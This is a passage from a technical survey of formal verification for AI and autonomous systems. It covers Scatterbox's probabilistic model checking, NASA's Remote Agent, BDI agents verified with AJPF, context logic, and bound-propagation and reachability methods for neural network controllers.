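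The last module contains the decision. Scatterbox downloads a message, estimates the two numbers and compares their product with the threshold. If the product is too low and the user's context is unknown, it checks the calendar. Otherwise it waits and checks again every 30 seconds, for up to 300 seconds. It sends the message by Bluetooth if the user is at home or in an office, and as a text message anywhere else.

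#### What the checker measured

The obvious property to check is that the system's belief always matches the truth:

□ (B_intr = intr)

In *A roadmap to pervasive systems verification*, Konur and Fisher (2015) give this formula to check whether Scatterbox judges its users accurately. The published probabilities are for a different property, which compares Scatterbox's decisions, instead of its beliefs, with the true values. Whenever Scatterbox forwards a message, the product of the *true* interruptibility and the *true* importance should reach the threshold, and whenever it decides to wait, that product should be below the threshold.

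A wrong belief does not always cause a wrong decision. If Scatterbox believes that Bob's interruptibility is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the product for his wife's message rises from 0.27 to 0.36, and Scatterbox sends the message either way. But the product for the message about the deadline rises from 0.18 to 0.24, so Scatterbox wrongly interrupts the meeting.

Konur and colleagues varied the accuracy of the sensors from 0 to 100% and found that it strongly affected the probability of correct decisions. The accuracy of the e-mail classifier had a similar effect. The calendar mattered less, because Scatterbox consults it only when the sensors don't reveal the context. Even with perfect accuracy, the probability never exceeded 0.95, because the user may move to another context just after Scatterbox has decided. To reduce this error, an engineer would have to make the system react faster.

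They then set all three accuracies to 75% and asked about delivery:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| a message of any importance arrives eventually | 0.68 |
| a message of any importance arrives within 200 seconds | 0.60 |
| an important message (0.9 or more) arrives eventually | 0.88 |
| an important message arrives within 200 seconds | 0.83 |
| an unimportant message (0.3 or less) arrives although the user's interruptibility is 0.3 or less | 0.11 |

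The last event is the one a user would complain about. The true product is at most 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.2 Scatterbox should hold the message. If the message arrives anyway, the system misjudged something or the user moved in the meantime. Raising the three accuracies to 90% reduced the probability from 0.11 to 0.04. Designers can use such figures to decide whether better sensors are worth the price.

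The 75% was an assumption, not a measurement of Scatterbox. The 0.68 is an average over the model's states, so it doesn't predict what share of a real inbox would arrive. If the inbox were full of jokes, the share would be lower. The model leaves the user's moves open, as an MDP does with its actions, but Konur and colleagues report a single probability for each event without explaining how they settled those choices.

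The model had about 1.2 × 10⁸ states and 2.6 × 10⁹ transitions. PRISM built it in four seconds and took two to thirteen minutes per query on an ordinary computer of the time. Konur and colleagues attribute the size mainly to the detailed description of the user's movements and their timing. They estimate that using coarser time steps and grouping similar contexts would shrink the model by two to three orders of magnitude. They conclude that any context-aware system whose model needs exact user behaviour will have this problem, even if the system itself is small.

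Scatterbox has a full model of the AI, from sensing to action. It was easy to write because the designers had chosen a product and a threshold. The e-mail classifier, the component closest to modern AI, is represented only by an accuracy figure, an early and simple example of a statistical model of perception. The system's actions barely affect what it senses later, since forwarding a message has no effect on where the user goes next. A heating controller, by contrast, changes the temperature it will sense a minute later, so its errors can build up in a way that Scatterbox's cannot.

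### Four aspects and many logics

Home care needs many more kinds of requirement than messaging. In *Towards the Verification of Pervasive Systems*, Arapinis, Calder and colleagues (2009) tried to formalise what MATCH, a project on technology for care at home, should guarantee. They used a language for access rights to state that food delivery staff cannot see mental health records, and a calculus for security protocols to state that strangers outside the house cannot track a patient's radio tag. Ordinary temporal logic was enough to state that sensors never go offline while a patient is in danger. A deadline for help required a logic with clocks, and a 95% chance of meeting the deadline required PCTL. According to Konur and colleagues, the paper stated these properties but did not verify them.

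Konur and Fisher's roadmap brings order to this variety by separating four aspects of a pervasive system:

- Multi-dimensional activity covers time, uncertainty, knowledge, cooperation and whatever else the requirements mention together.
- Autonomous decision-making covers the choices that software makes without direct human control.
- Humans in the loop are the people whose behaviour the system depends on.
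- Context dependence means that the system behaves differently in different situations.

#### Combining logics

For the first aspect, Konur and Fisher combine existing logics instead of inventing a new one for every system. They give the example of a patient who needs medicine and believes, with a probability of 65%, that a nurse robot will want to help within ten minutes. This mixes belief, probability, time and goals:

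needs_medicine → B≥0.65 ◇≤10 G help

B≥0.65 stands for the patient's belief with at least that probability, ◇≤10 for "within ten minutes", and G for the robot's goal.

The simplest combination, temporalisation, puts formulas of one logic inside a temporal logic. It can express "in ten minutes, the patient will believe that the robot is broken", where the belief is inside the statement about time, but not "the patient believes that the robot will come in ten minutes", where the statement about time is inside the belief. A fusion of the two logics can express both because their operators can be nested in any order. A product makes the two logics interact more closely, so their operators can often swap places. "The patient believes that the door will always be locked" may then become equivalent to "the patient will always believe that the door is locked". This is a strong assumption, since the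 patient might change their mind. Products also tend to be harder to compute with.

A checker for a fusion can reuse the checkers for its parts. In the nurse example, it can start with the innermost part of the formula and mark the states in which the robot wants to help. It then marks the states from which the system reaches one of those states within ten minutes, and finally the states in which the patient believes strongly enough that this will happen. Each step treats the previous marks as simple facts, so nobody has to write a new checker for the whole formula.

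#### One aspect at a time

Konur and Fisher use different methods for the other aspects. For autonomous decisions, they use programs written in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, which model checkers can check directly. For people, they use Brahms, a language for describing humans and robots as agents with activities, locations and beliefs. A translator turns a Brahms model into input for the model checker Spin. For context, they point to Scatterbox and to a richer idea in which a context is itself an agent that can change how other agents behave. In one example, an agent that wants to cook but doesn't know how enters the context "chef" and receives plans for risotto, steak and pizza. This changes the agent's policy, so a proof about its earlier policy no longer applies.

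Konur and Fisher verify these aspects separately and leave a combined framework to future work. They say such a framework may be so complex that it needs simplifications and limits on how the aspects interact.

One of their examples shows what can be missed when the teamwork and the sensor are checked separately. A robot puts medicine on Bob's tray and checks every hour whether he has taken it. If he hasn't, it reminds him, and after two reminders it notifies the house. The Brahms program assumes that the robot always detects correctly whether the medicine is gone. If the robot instead mistook an untouched dose for a taken one in one check out of ten, it would stop reminding him. When Bob took nothing, it would then give both reminders with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so in at least 19% of cases the house would never be notified. Separate checks would find only that the sensor is 90% accurate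 and that the teamwork always gets the notification to the house.

### What each tradition left out

Schmidtke traces such gaps to three research traditions, each of which simplifies a different part of an intelligent system:

| Perspective | What it describes well | What it simplifies or omits |
|---|---|---|
| control systems and cyber-physical systems | continuous motion, sensors and actuators | reasoning, which shrinks to an automaton or a delay |
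| intelligent robots | sensing and acting together with learning or reasoning | interaction with other robots and people, and proofs about learned behaviour |
| software agents | knowledge, strategies and communication | bodies, sensors and the physical world |

The table shows why adding another method rarely solved the problem. An engineer could model the room with control theory and the negotiation between users with methods from agent research, but the first model uses equations and the second uses logical statements. Connecting them requires translating 420 lux into "too dark for office work", and an error in that translation can invalidate both halves of the proof. Schmidtke's own research programme, context logic, is an attempt to express both models in related languages.

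Schmidtke also considers it infeasible to compute the reachable set of a context-aware building, partly because people can keep adding rules and the behaviour in each room depends on how all the rules interact. Calder, Gray and Unsworth (2009), in *Tightly coupled verification of pervasive systems*, address this problem by making the configuration part of the model. Their check was modest, however, since according to Konur and colleagues it looked for redundant rules in a health-care system and left out time and uncertainty.

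Schmidtke proposes that manufacturers verify a vehicle at one mapped intersection at a time, instead of seeking proofs that hold everywhere. The verification would account for details such as the angle of the sun on the traffic lights. The vehicle would hand control to the driver or stop before leaving the verified area. This makes the physical model much smaller but doesn't simplify the driving software, so the manufacturer would still need a description of how the software reacts at the chosen intersection.

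The diagnosis fits the studies above well, provided one gives "simplify" as much weight as "leave out". Scatterbox's model contains its complete decision rule, Hy-tccp can contain any control program a designer writes in it, and the Brahms model contains the robot's plans. In each case the modeller could copy the decision-making from a design that people had written, and did not have to discover a policy that training had produced.

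### A learning system in UPPAAL

*Semantic Knowledge Based Reinforcement Learning Formalism for Smart Learning Environments* (Hassan, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) seems to close this gap, since its title mentions reinforcement learning and it verifies its system with a model checker. It describes a university whose software agents manage classrooms, timetables and security. The study builds on earlier work on agents with defeasible rules, which other rules can overrule when they conflict. Rakib and Ul Haque had already applied model checking to such agents, without the learning, in *Modeling and verifying context-aware non-monotonic reasoning agents*.

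In the classroom, the projector turns on when at least five people are present and off when there are fewer. The cooling runs in its normal mode between 18 and 25 degrees. If a camera detects suspicious activity, the security agent notifies the controller. Designers write all the rules in advance and give each an initial priority. The agents then receive rewards and punishments for their actions. These can change the priorities, so the system learns which rule to follow when several apply.

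Hassan and colleagues modelled the case study in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. One part of the model follows a class and checks whether it takes place at the right time and in the right room. Another follows the response to suspicious activity. They report that the desired safety, liveness and reachability properties hold, and that the shortest analysis took 0.002 seconds and used 34,712 kilobytes of memory. They consider this better than earlier results but concede that the comparison is only general. The speed probably comes more from the model's small size than from a better method. Scatterbox's queries took minutes because they covered a hundred million states.

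The learned policy does not appear to enter the UPPAAL model. Hassan and colleagues define states, actions and rewards as a Markov decision process, but they describe no step that transfers a trained policy, or the priorities after training, into the model checker. They describe checking only the behaviour that the designers specified. Their results therefore support the hand-written rules but do not show how the system behaves after rewards have changed the order of priorities.

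The order of the rules can change what the system does. Suppose one rule turns the lights on when a camera detects an intruder, and another saves energy by turning them off when no class is in progress. With the security rule first, the lights come on during a break-in at night. If the agents collect many small rewards for saving energy, the energy rule may move ahead of the security rule, and the room stays dark. A proof that used the initial priorities would still be correct for those priorities, but it would not apply to the system after they changed.

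Because learning here only reorders fixed rules, a verifier could account for it without knowing how the agents were trained. The model would allow any order of priorities at every step, which over-approximates what the agents could learn. Any safety property that passed this check would hold whatever rewards the agents received. The lighting system would fail the check because some orders leave the room dark, and the engineer would then have to find out which orders the training can produce.

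## Decision-making described in logic

Some AI systems store what they know, or how they decide, as statements in a formal language. A verifier can then work from those statements instead of reconstructing a policy from behaviour. NASA engineers tried this on Remote Agent, which in May 1999 became the first AI software to control a working spacecraft, the Deep Space One probe. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes its three parts. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, an executive turned the schedule into commands, and a diagnosis engine, Livingstone, monitored the spacecraft for faults and suggested repairs.

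### Remote Agent's diagnosis engine

Livingstone worked from a declarative model, which lists facts about the equipment without any instructions for using them. Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, give the example of a valve with two normal modes, open and closed, and two failure modes, stuck open and stuck closed. The model of the valve contains statements such as these:

- In the closed mode, the flow is off.
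- An "open" command takes a closed valve to the open mode.
- A valve in any mode can enter a failure mode at any time.

Suppose the executive sends an "open" command to a closed valve. Livingstone predicts that fuel will flow. If the sensor reports no flow, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of modes, across all components, that fits the reading. A valve stuck closed would explain the missing flow. If each component fails about once in a thousand cases, an explanation with one failure is about a thousand times more likely than one with two independent failures. Livingstone then looks for commands that lead from the diagnosed state back to a working one.

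The reasoning engine stayed the same from one application to the next, and only the model of the equipment changed. Pecheur (2003), in *Verification of Intelligent Software*, therefore suggests that experts prove the engine correct once, so that developers can rely on it as programmers rely on a compiler. The model for each application must still be verified. Pecheur and Simmons wrote a program that translates a Livingstone model into the input language of the model checker SMV and translates any counterexample back, so developers don't have to read SMV code.

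Some of the properties they checked apply to any such model. Each mode should be reachable, and in each mode exactly one transition condition should hold at every step. If two conditions hold at once, the component has to enter two modes together, and if none holds, the model doesn't determine what happens next. Other properties concern particular equipment, for example that a certain valve can always reach a high flow as long as nothing has failed. In the Deep Space One models, which were several thousand lines long, the check found several minor bugs that extensive conventional testing had missed. A later model described a plant for making rocket fuel from the atmosphere of Mars. It had about 10⁵⁰ states, but SMV processed it in less than a minute, partly because every state was at most three transitions from the start.

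These checks cover the AI's knowledge of the spacecraft but not the conclusions it draws from it. Pecheur and Simmons acknowledge that they cannot show that Livingstone will identify a fault correctly, but a model checker can show that correct identification is impossible. Menzies and Pecheur describe how it runs two copies of the model side by side and looks for a pair of runs that have the same commands and sensor readings but need different diagnoses. If a stuck valve and an empty tank both stop the flow, and no sensor measures the tank, then no diagnosis engine can tell them apart, and the engineers need to add a sensor.

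### The failure in flight

Remote Agent failed in flight because of a fault in its executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had checked part of the executive in 1997. They condensed about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model by hand, which took twelve person-weeks, and then spent about a week checking it with the model checker SPIN. They found five errors. One involved a task that checks for new events and goes to sleep if there are none. If an event arrives after the check but before the task is asleep, the task misses it.

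Less than a day after Remote Agent took control of the probe, two tasks in the executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide. The cause was the same kind of error, in code written after the 1997 check. More than 300 hours of system testing had not triggered it. The ground team found the problem within a day, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives later that week.

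A correct declarative model could not have prevented this failure, because the error was in the ordinary software that carried out the decisions. The 1997 check could not have caught the error either, because the hand-made model covered only the code that existed at the time. Writing such models took effort, so the NASA group developed Java PathFinder, a tool for checking Java programs. Its second version runs the program itself on a modified Java virtual machine, and researchers later extended that version to check AI agents.

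### How a BDI agent decides

Livingstone's model describes equipment, whereas a BDI agent's program contains the decision rule. The programmer writes decisions in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (chosen plans). A belief is a statement in the agent's memory, and it may be false. Konur and Fisher's *roadmap to pervasive systems verification* relied on such programs for autonomous decisions.

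Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a BDI language called Gwendolen. One of their agents is an adaptive cruise control. Slightly simplified, one of its plans is:

goal at_speed_limit : believes can_accelerate ← accelerate, wait

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the goal of driving at the speed limit. The condition between the colon and the arrow must hold for the agent to use the plan, and the actions come after the arrow. A separate rule adds the belief can_accelerate when the agent believes that the gap to the next car is safe and that the driver is using neither pedal. Without that belief, the agent follows another plan for the same goal and waits until the belief is added.

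The agent repeats a reasoning cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from the latest perceptions.
2. It processes messages from other agents.
3. It selects an intention to work on.
4. If the intention needs a plan, it finds one whose trigger matches and whose condition is true.
5. It carries out the next step of the plan, which may change a belief, add a goal or send a command to the control system.

Suppose the car is below the speed limit and the agent gains the belief "safe". The agent selects the plan above and accelerates. If the car ahead then slows down, the agent loses the belief "safe", which triggers another plan whose action is to brake.

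Software that Dennis and colleagues call an abstraction engine turns sensor readings, such as a distance of 41.3 metres, into a few statements, such as "safe", and passes only these statements to the agent. This keeps the number of situations that the agent can distinguish small enough for model checking.

### Running the agent on every combination of beliefs

The model checker for these agents, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), runs the real agent program, so nobody has to write a separate model of it. Only the outside world is replaced, by a small environment program that supplies beliefs at random. At each random choice, the checker saves the current state, follows one outcome, and later returns to try the others.

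Engineers read the code of the abstraction engine to find out which beliefs can arrive. The simplest version of the cruise control has four possible beliefs: safe, at the speed limit, driver accelerating and driver braking. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In four of them, the driver is braking and accelerating at the same time. A sensible driver wouldn't do this, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report it.

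The properties use temporal logic with extra operators, including B for what the agent believes, I for what it intends and A for the action it has just taken. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, state the general requirement for a safe agent roughly like this:

B(φ → ◇ bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. AJPF accepts only simple facts inside B, so in practice an engineer checks particular cases. For a building where the vent should not open twice in quick succession, the property could be:

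□ (B opened_recently → ¬I open_vent)

Dennis and colleagues proved □ (A accelerate → B safe) for the cruise control, which means that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe.

### Satellites that move into formation

The largest case study by Dennis and colleagues involves satellites in low Earth orbit that must form a line or a square. Each has three thrusters, x, y and z, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one breaks. The agent requests a route from a separate program and tells the control system to follow it. The team tested the software in simulation and on physical models of satellites in a laboratory before they verified the agent.

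| Situation | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one satellite, no failures | if routes always arrive and following one always leads to the belief "in position", the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| one satellite, any thruster may break | if routes always arrive, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
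| one satellite, only thruster x may break | if, in addition to the conditions in the top row, switching fuel lines always works and no break forces the agent to give up, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |
| leader of four satellites | if every satellite confirms its position, the leader eventually believes that the line is complete | 1,381 | 18 min |
| leader that changes the formation | if every satellite confirms its position, a belief that the square is complete eventually leads to a belief that the line is complete | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

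The work exposed errors that simulation and testing had missed. The program had no suitable plan for some rapid changes, such as a report that a newly repaired thruster had broken again, so the team added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues describe another error, in which a satellite that received new instructions during a repair could try to move to two places at once.

These checks involved far fewer states than Livingstone's 10⁵⁰ but took much longer. The slowest processed about 3.5 states a second, because AJPF has to execute the agent's code to produce each new state. This slowness is also why one check allowed only thruster x to break. Adding the corresponding conditions for y and z made the check too large to finish in a reasonable time, so the guarantee of eventual success doesn't cover a satellite whose y thruster fails.

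### From beliefs to the physical system

Every result in the table is about what an agent believes. To conclude that a satellite really reaches its position, an engineer needs two more results. Control engineers have to show that the routes lead to that position and that following them works, and someone has to show that a satellite is in position when it believes it is. The conclusion then follows from all three results by ordinary logical deduction. Dennis and colleagues proved the result about the agent and assumed the other two. They doubt that anyone could guarantee that following a route always succeeds.

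They prefer this to a detailed simulation of space because the assumptions appear in the theorem, where a reader can dispute them. In a simpler example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. AJPF showed that unless the robot comes to believe that it has found someone, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. An automatic theorem prover then used this result to prove that the robot finds the person, assuming that the sensors and motors work and the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because they might always be in a different square from the robot.

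With the cruise control, another team had already verified the physical side. Loos and colleagues had used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that cars do not collide if each one accelerates only when the gap ahead is safe. The safe gap follows from the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still accelerating. Let v be the follower's speed, w the leader's speed, t the reaction time, a the follower's greatest acceleration, b its weakest braking and c the leader's hardest braking. The follower travels vt + at²/2 before it reacts and (v + at)²/2b while it brakes, and the leader needs w²/2c to stop. The gap is therefore safe if

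gap > vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2b − w²/2c

For two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 5 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the gap must exceed about 55 metres.

The proof that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap is safe connects the agent's program to this result. The agent can then have goals and follow traffic rules, such as returning to the left lane after overtaking, without anyone repeating the physical proof. The connection is incomplete because the physical proof also requires a moving car to brake whenever the gap is not safe, and the property Dennis and colleagues report covers only acceleration. A car that kept a steady speed towards a stationary lorry would satisfy it. The agent does have a plan for braking, so the missing property may well hold, but it has to be checked separately.

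### A right choice based on a false belief

Suppose a programmer omits the term vt from the formula for the safe gap. The calculation then treats any gap above about 40 metres as safe, although the agent needs 55 metres. At 45 metres, the agent receives the belief "safe" and may accelerate. The proof about the agent is still correct, because the agent did believe that the gap was safe.

Fisher and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately. They argue that no model of the real world can be exact, so nobody can be certain what an action will lead to. They also compare the agent to a person. We usually say that someone acted safely if they considered the information they had and competently made the safest choice. The safety case for an aircraft normally assumes that a well-informed pilot will try to keep it safe, and engineers can verify the same assumption for an agent. For an unmanned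 aircraft, Fisher and colleagues checked three rules written for human pilots, including the rule that an aircraft turns right when another approaches head-on. Such proofs also help distinguish an agent that chose a course it believed to be dangerous from one that had the wrong information.

However, the people in a building care about what happens to them, and the property "if the agent believes there is a fire, it starts an evacuation" holds even when nobody has connected the smoke detector. The comparison with pilots also supports this objection, since aviation authorities test pilots' eyesight as well as their judgement. Fisher and colleagues agree that somebody has to establish how accurate the agent's beliefs are, but treat this as a separate task.

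That task can be the harder one. The proof about the search robot assumes that its sensors are always right. If a sensor is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 100 readings are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of runs, the assumption is false and the proof guarantees nothing. For this reason, Dennis and colleagues want to extend their method to probabilities, which would require a statistical model of perception errors.

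A proof about beliefs is therefore most useful when the decisions are complicated and the sensing is simple. A satellite that recognises a broken fuel line by a drop in pressure fits this description fairly well. For a car that has to recognise pedestrians, most of the risk may come from wrong beliefs. Because AJPF tries every combination of beliefs, its proof about the car's decisions would hold with any neural network processing the camera images, even one that never detected a pedestrian.

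The agent's rules can be wrong as well. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that ranks its options by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's survival third. AJPF showed that the robot sacrifices itself only if every alternative would break one of the two higher laws. This confirms that the program applies the ranking correctly, but the people around the robot may want a different ranking.

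### Ontologies that describe a changing system

The cruise control agent uses "safe" without defining it, because other software calculates whether the gap is safe. In a system that controls a building and uses hundreds of such terms, the definitions depend on each other, and a verifier needs them in a form that software can check. An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a subject, with statements that define how its terms relate, such as "every meeting room is a room". Existing tools can check whether a description of a situation contradicts the ontology.

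Schmidtke and Woo point out that these tools do not cover how a system changes. They want to verify context-aware systems with methods that build on ontologies and also cover change. For example, the Bluetooth receiver on the wall between two rooms did not fit into a tree of places, but an ontology can state directly that its range overlaps both rooms and that a phone is in only one room at a time. When the receiver detects a phone, a checker could then follow both possibilities and discard any later state that contradicts the ontology. *Towards Ontology-Based Formal Verification Methods* is, as its title indicates, a step towards such methods and not a finished tool.

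In *A Logical Framework for the Representation and Verification of Context-aware Agents*, Rakib and Ul Haque apply a working model checker to a related idea. Here too, designers write the knowledge from which an agent's rules are derived, in this case as an ontology in OWL 2 RL, a standard ontology language limited to what simple rules can express. The logic has operators for belief and communication, and it limits each agent's time, memory and messages. An engineer can therefore check both whether a conclusion follows from an agent's rules and whether the agent will reach it in time. Rakib and Ul Haque encode the agents in Maude, a language with its own model checker.

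### Context logic

Schmidtke has been developing context logic since 2007, partly to explain how symbols such as "too dark" can get their meaning from sensor readings. Its basic statement is a ⊑ b, which means that every situation in which a holds is also one in which b holds. For example, "presentation ⊑ dark" means that the room is dark whenever there is a presentation. The logic has three layers:

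- CLA, the base, can express as much as propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- CL0 is a richer language without "every" or "some". It is still decidable, so a procedure exists that always finishes with the right answer.
- CL1 adds "every" and "some" in full. In ordinary logic, this step removes the guarantee that a procedure can answer every question.

In 2018, Schmidtke showed that reasoning in the base layer can run on the activation bit vector machine. This is a variant of an architecture by Pentti Kanerva, which represents each symbol as a long string of random bits and computes with whole strings at once. The original reasoning algorithm could take exponential time, and the learning method was only a sketch. Schmidtke has since published reasoning and learning algorithms that run in time proportional to the length of the input.

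The learning algorithm collects snapshots of situations that the system has experienced and joins them with "or". After three snapshots of a meeting room, the result might be:

(presentation ∧ dark ∧ ¬heater) ∨ (¬presentation ∧ ¬dark ∧ heater) ∨ (¬presentation ∧ dark ∧ ¬heater)

The only snapshot with a presentation is also dark, so this description supports "presentation ⊑ dark". The system can reason with what it has learned in the same logic a designer would use to write rules by hand, which most learned controllers don't allow. Snapshots that also record the controller's actions, as these do for the heater, describe part of its policy. In these three snapshots, the heater is on exactly when the room is not dark, and an engineer could compare this with the intended rule.

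Such a description covers only what the system has experienced. None of the three snapshots includes a fire alarm. Unless someone adds information about alarms, both "alarm ⊑ dark" and "alarm ⊑ ¬dark" hold in the snapshots, because no snapshot contradicts either. A verifier who treated the learned description as complete could "prove" almost anything about a fire. The fast algorithms are also probabilistic, so they can give wrong answers. That may be acceptable for a system that needs a quick guess, but a safety proof would need a bound on the error or a slower, exact check.

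Schmidtke's algorithms cover only the base layer of context logic. To verify a vehicle at an intersection, as Schmidtke proposes, an engineer would also have to describe continuous motion, other road users and the vehicle's decisions in compatible languages, and this part remains a proposal.

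## Neural networks described exactly, in a loop with the physical system

An engineer can understand the plans of a BDI agent or a rule such as "presentation ⊑ dark" by reading them, but not the weights of a trained neural network. A verification tool can still calculate with the weights, because they define an exact formula for the network's output. For controllers with up to about a thousand neurons, tools can combine this formula with the equations of the physical system and prove how the controller and the system behave together.

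### The network as a formula

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers, with no loops and no memory. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function to every result. In a ReLU network, this function is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. If h₀ is the input, hidden layer k computes

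hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

and the output is one more weighted sum, without the ReLU. Each number in a hidden layer is the value of a neuron, which is "on" if the value is positive and "off" if it is zero.

Two neurons are enough to control the heater in a room at temperature x:

u = ReLU(21 − x) − ReLU(19 − x)

Above 21 degrees, both neurons are off and the heater's power u is 0. Between 19 and 21 degrees, only the first neuron is on, so u = 21 − x. Below 19 degrees, both are on and u = (21 − x) − (19 − x) = 2, which is full power. The graph of u has three straight pieces. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this sense, because for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network only computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are linear.

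### Exact search over on/off patterns

Suppose the heater's power must never exceed 2 at temperatures between 18 and 22 degrees. An exact method can check this one pattern at a time. Within a pattern, the output and the pattern's conditions are linear, so linear programming, a fast standard technique, finds the highest output. The maximum is 0 with both neurons off and 2 in each of the other two patterns described above. The fourth pattern, with only the second neuron on, cannot occur because the room would have to be both colder than 19 and warmer than 21 degrees. The property therefore holds. If it failed, the method would return a temperature at which the heater exceeds the limit.

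A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons each, which allows up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns per network. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) notes that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. No known method is fast for every such problem, and one that was could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly.

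One benchmark illustrates this connection by turning logic puzzles into neural networks. Edoardo Manino contributed it to a yearly competition for tools that analyse networks without the physical system, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A condition such as "a or b or not c" can become the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). Inputs are 0 for false and 1 for true, so the neuron outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons detect inputs between 0 and 1, which the puzzle does not allow. To decide whether the network can produce a certain output, a tool has to decide whether the puzzle has a solution. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so verifying a particular controller may still be feasible.

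### Passing bounds through the layers

A faster method passes a range of inputs through the layers. For temperatures from 18 to 22 degrees, 21 − x lies between −1 and 3, so the first neuron's value lies between 0 and 3. The second neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between −1 and 3. The true range is 0 to 2, so the method wrongly reports that the difference could exceed the limit of 2. Its upper bound is too high because it combines the first neuron's value at 18 degrees with a value of 0 for the second neuron, which occurs only at 19 degrees or above.

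Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each neuron depends on x. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number m, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. For the heater, the upper bound on the first neuron and the lower bound on the second give

u ≤ 0.75(22 − x) − α(19 − x)

With α = 0, the right-hand side still reaches 3, but with α = 0.75 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 2.25. The tool α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, searches for good slopes automatically.

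Splitting the problem into two cases closes the remaining gap. If the second neuron is on, the room is colder than 19 degrees, so the first neuron is on too and u is exactly 2. If the second neuron is off, u equals the value of the first, which the linear bound shows is at most 2. This single split proves the property. Engineers call this combination of bounds and splitting "branch and bound", and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the competition use it on graphics processors.

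In the worst case, the tool keeps splitting until it knows whether each neuron is on or off, so it ends up doing the exact search. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, PyRAT, as complete for ReLU networks, meaning it always reaches a verdict given enough time. With a time limit, it may return "unknown".

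### From one decision to a closed loop

The heater's limit is an open-loop property, meaning that it concerns a single pass through the network and has the form "if the input is in this range, the output is in that range". It doesn't determine whether the room stays below 25 degrees, which also depends on how the room responds and what the network does with the next reading. Conversely, a network may give absurd outputs for some inputs without making the closed loop unsafe, if the system never reaches the states that produce those inputs.

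To analyse a closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states and repeats two calculations. It first bounds the network's output for these states. It then uses the physical equations to bound the states the system can reach before the network receives its next input. The resulting set is the starting point for the next round, so any looseness in the bounds can grow with each round.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Let x be the state, with negative values unsafe. The controller is a one-neuron network, u = −0.5·ReLU(x), and the next state is x + u. If x starts between 1 and 2, the controller halves it at every step, so x never becomes negative.

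Now suppose a tool bounds the network and the physics separately. For x between 1 and 2, u lies between −1 and −0.5. The lowest possible sum is 1 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. From this range, u lies between −0.75 and 0, so the state after the second step lies between −0.75 and 1.5:

| Step | True range of x | Range from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
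| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 to 0.25 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 10 | about 0.001 to 0.002 | −6.75 to 1.5 |

The tool raises a false alarm at the second step because of an error in the first. In the first step, it computed the lower bound of 0 by combining the state x = 1 with the action u = −1, which the network takes only when x = 2.

### Keeping the state and the action linked

The tool can avoid this mistake by writing the starting state as x = 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Here x is always positive, so the neuron is on and u = −0.75 − 0.25e. The sum x + u is 0.75 + 0.25e, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. The second step gives 0.375 + 0.125e, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.5. Both ranges are exact because the same e appears in x and u, so the calculation never combines a small state with a strong correction.

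A zonotope describes a set this way, using several unknowns like e, each multiplied by a constant. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the unknowns. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. The tools use polynomials because physical equations are rarely linear. For example, a robot with speed v and heading θ moves at v·cos θ in one direction, and both v and θ depend on the network's earlier outputs. Among the tools Sasaki and colleagues compare, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the physics.

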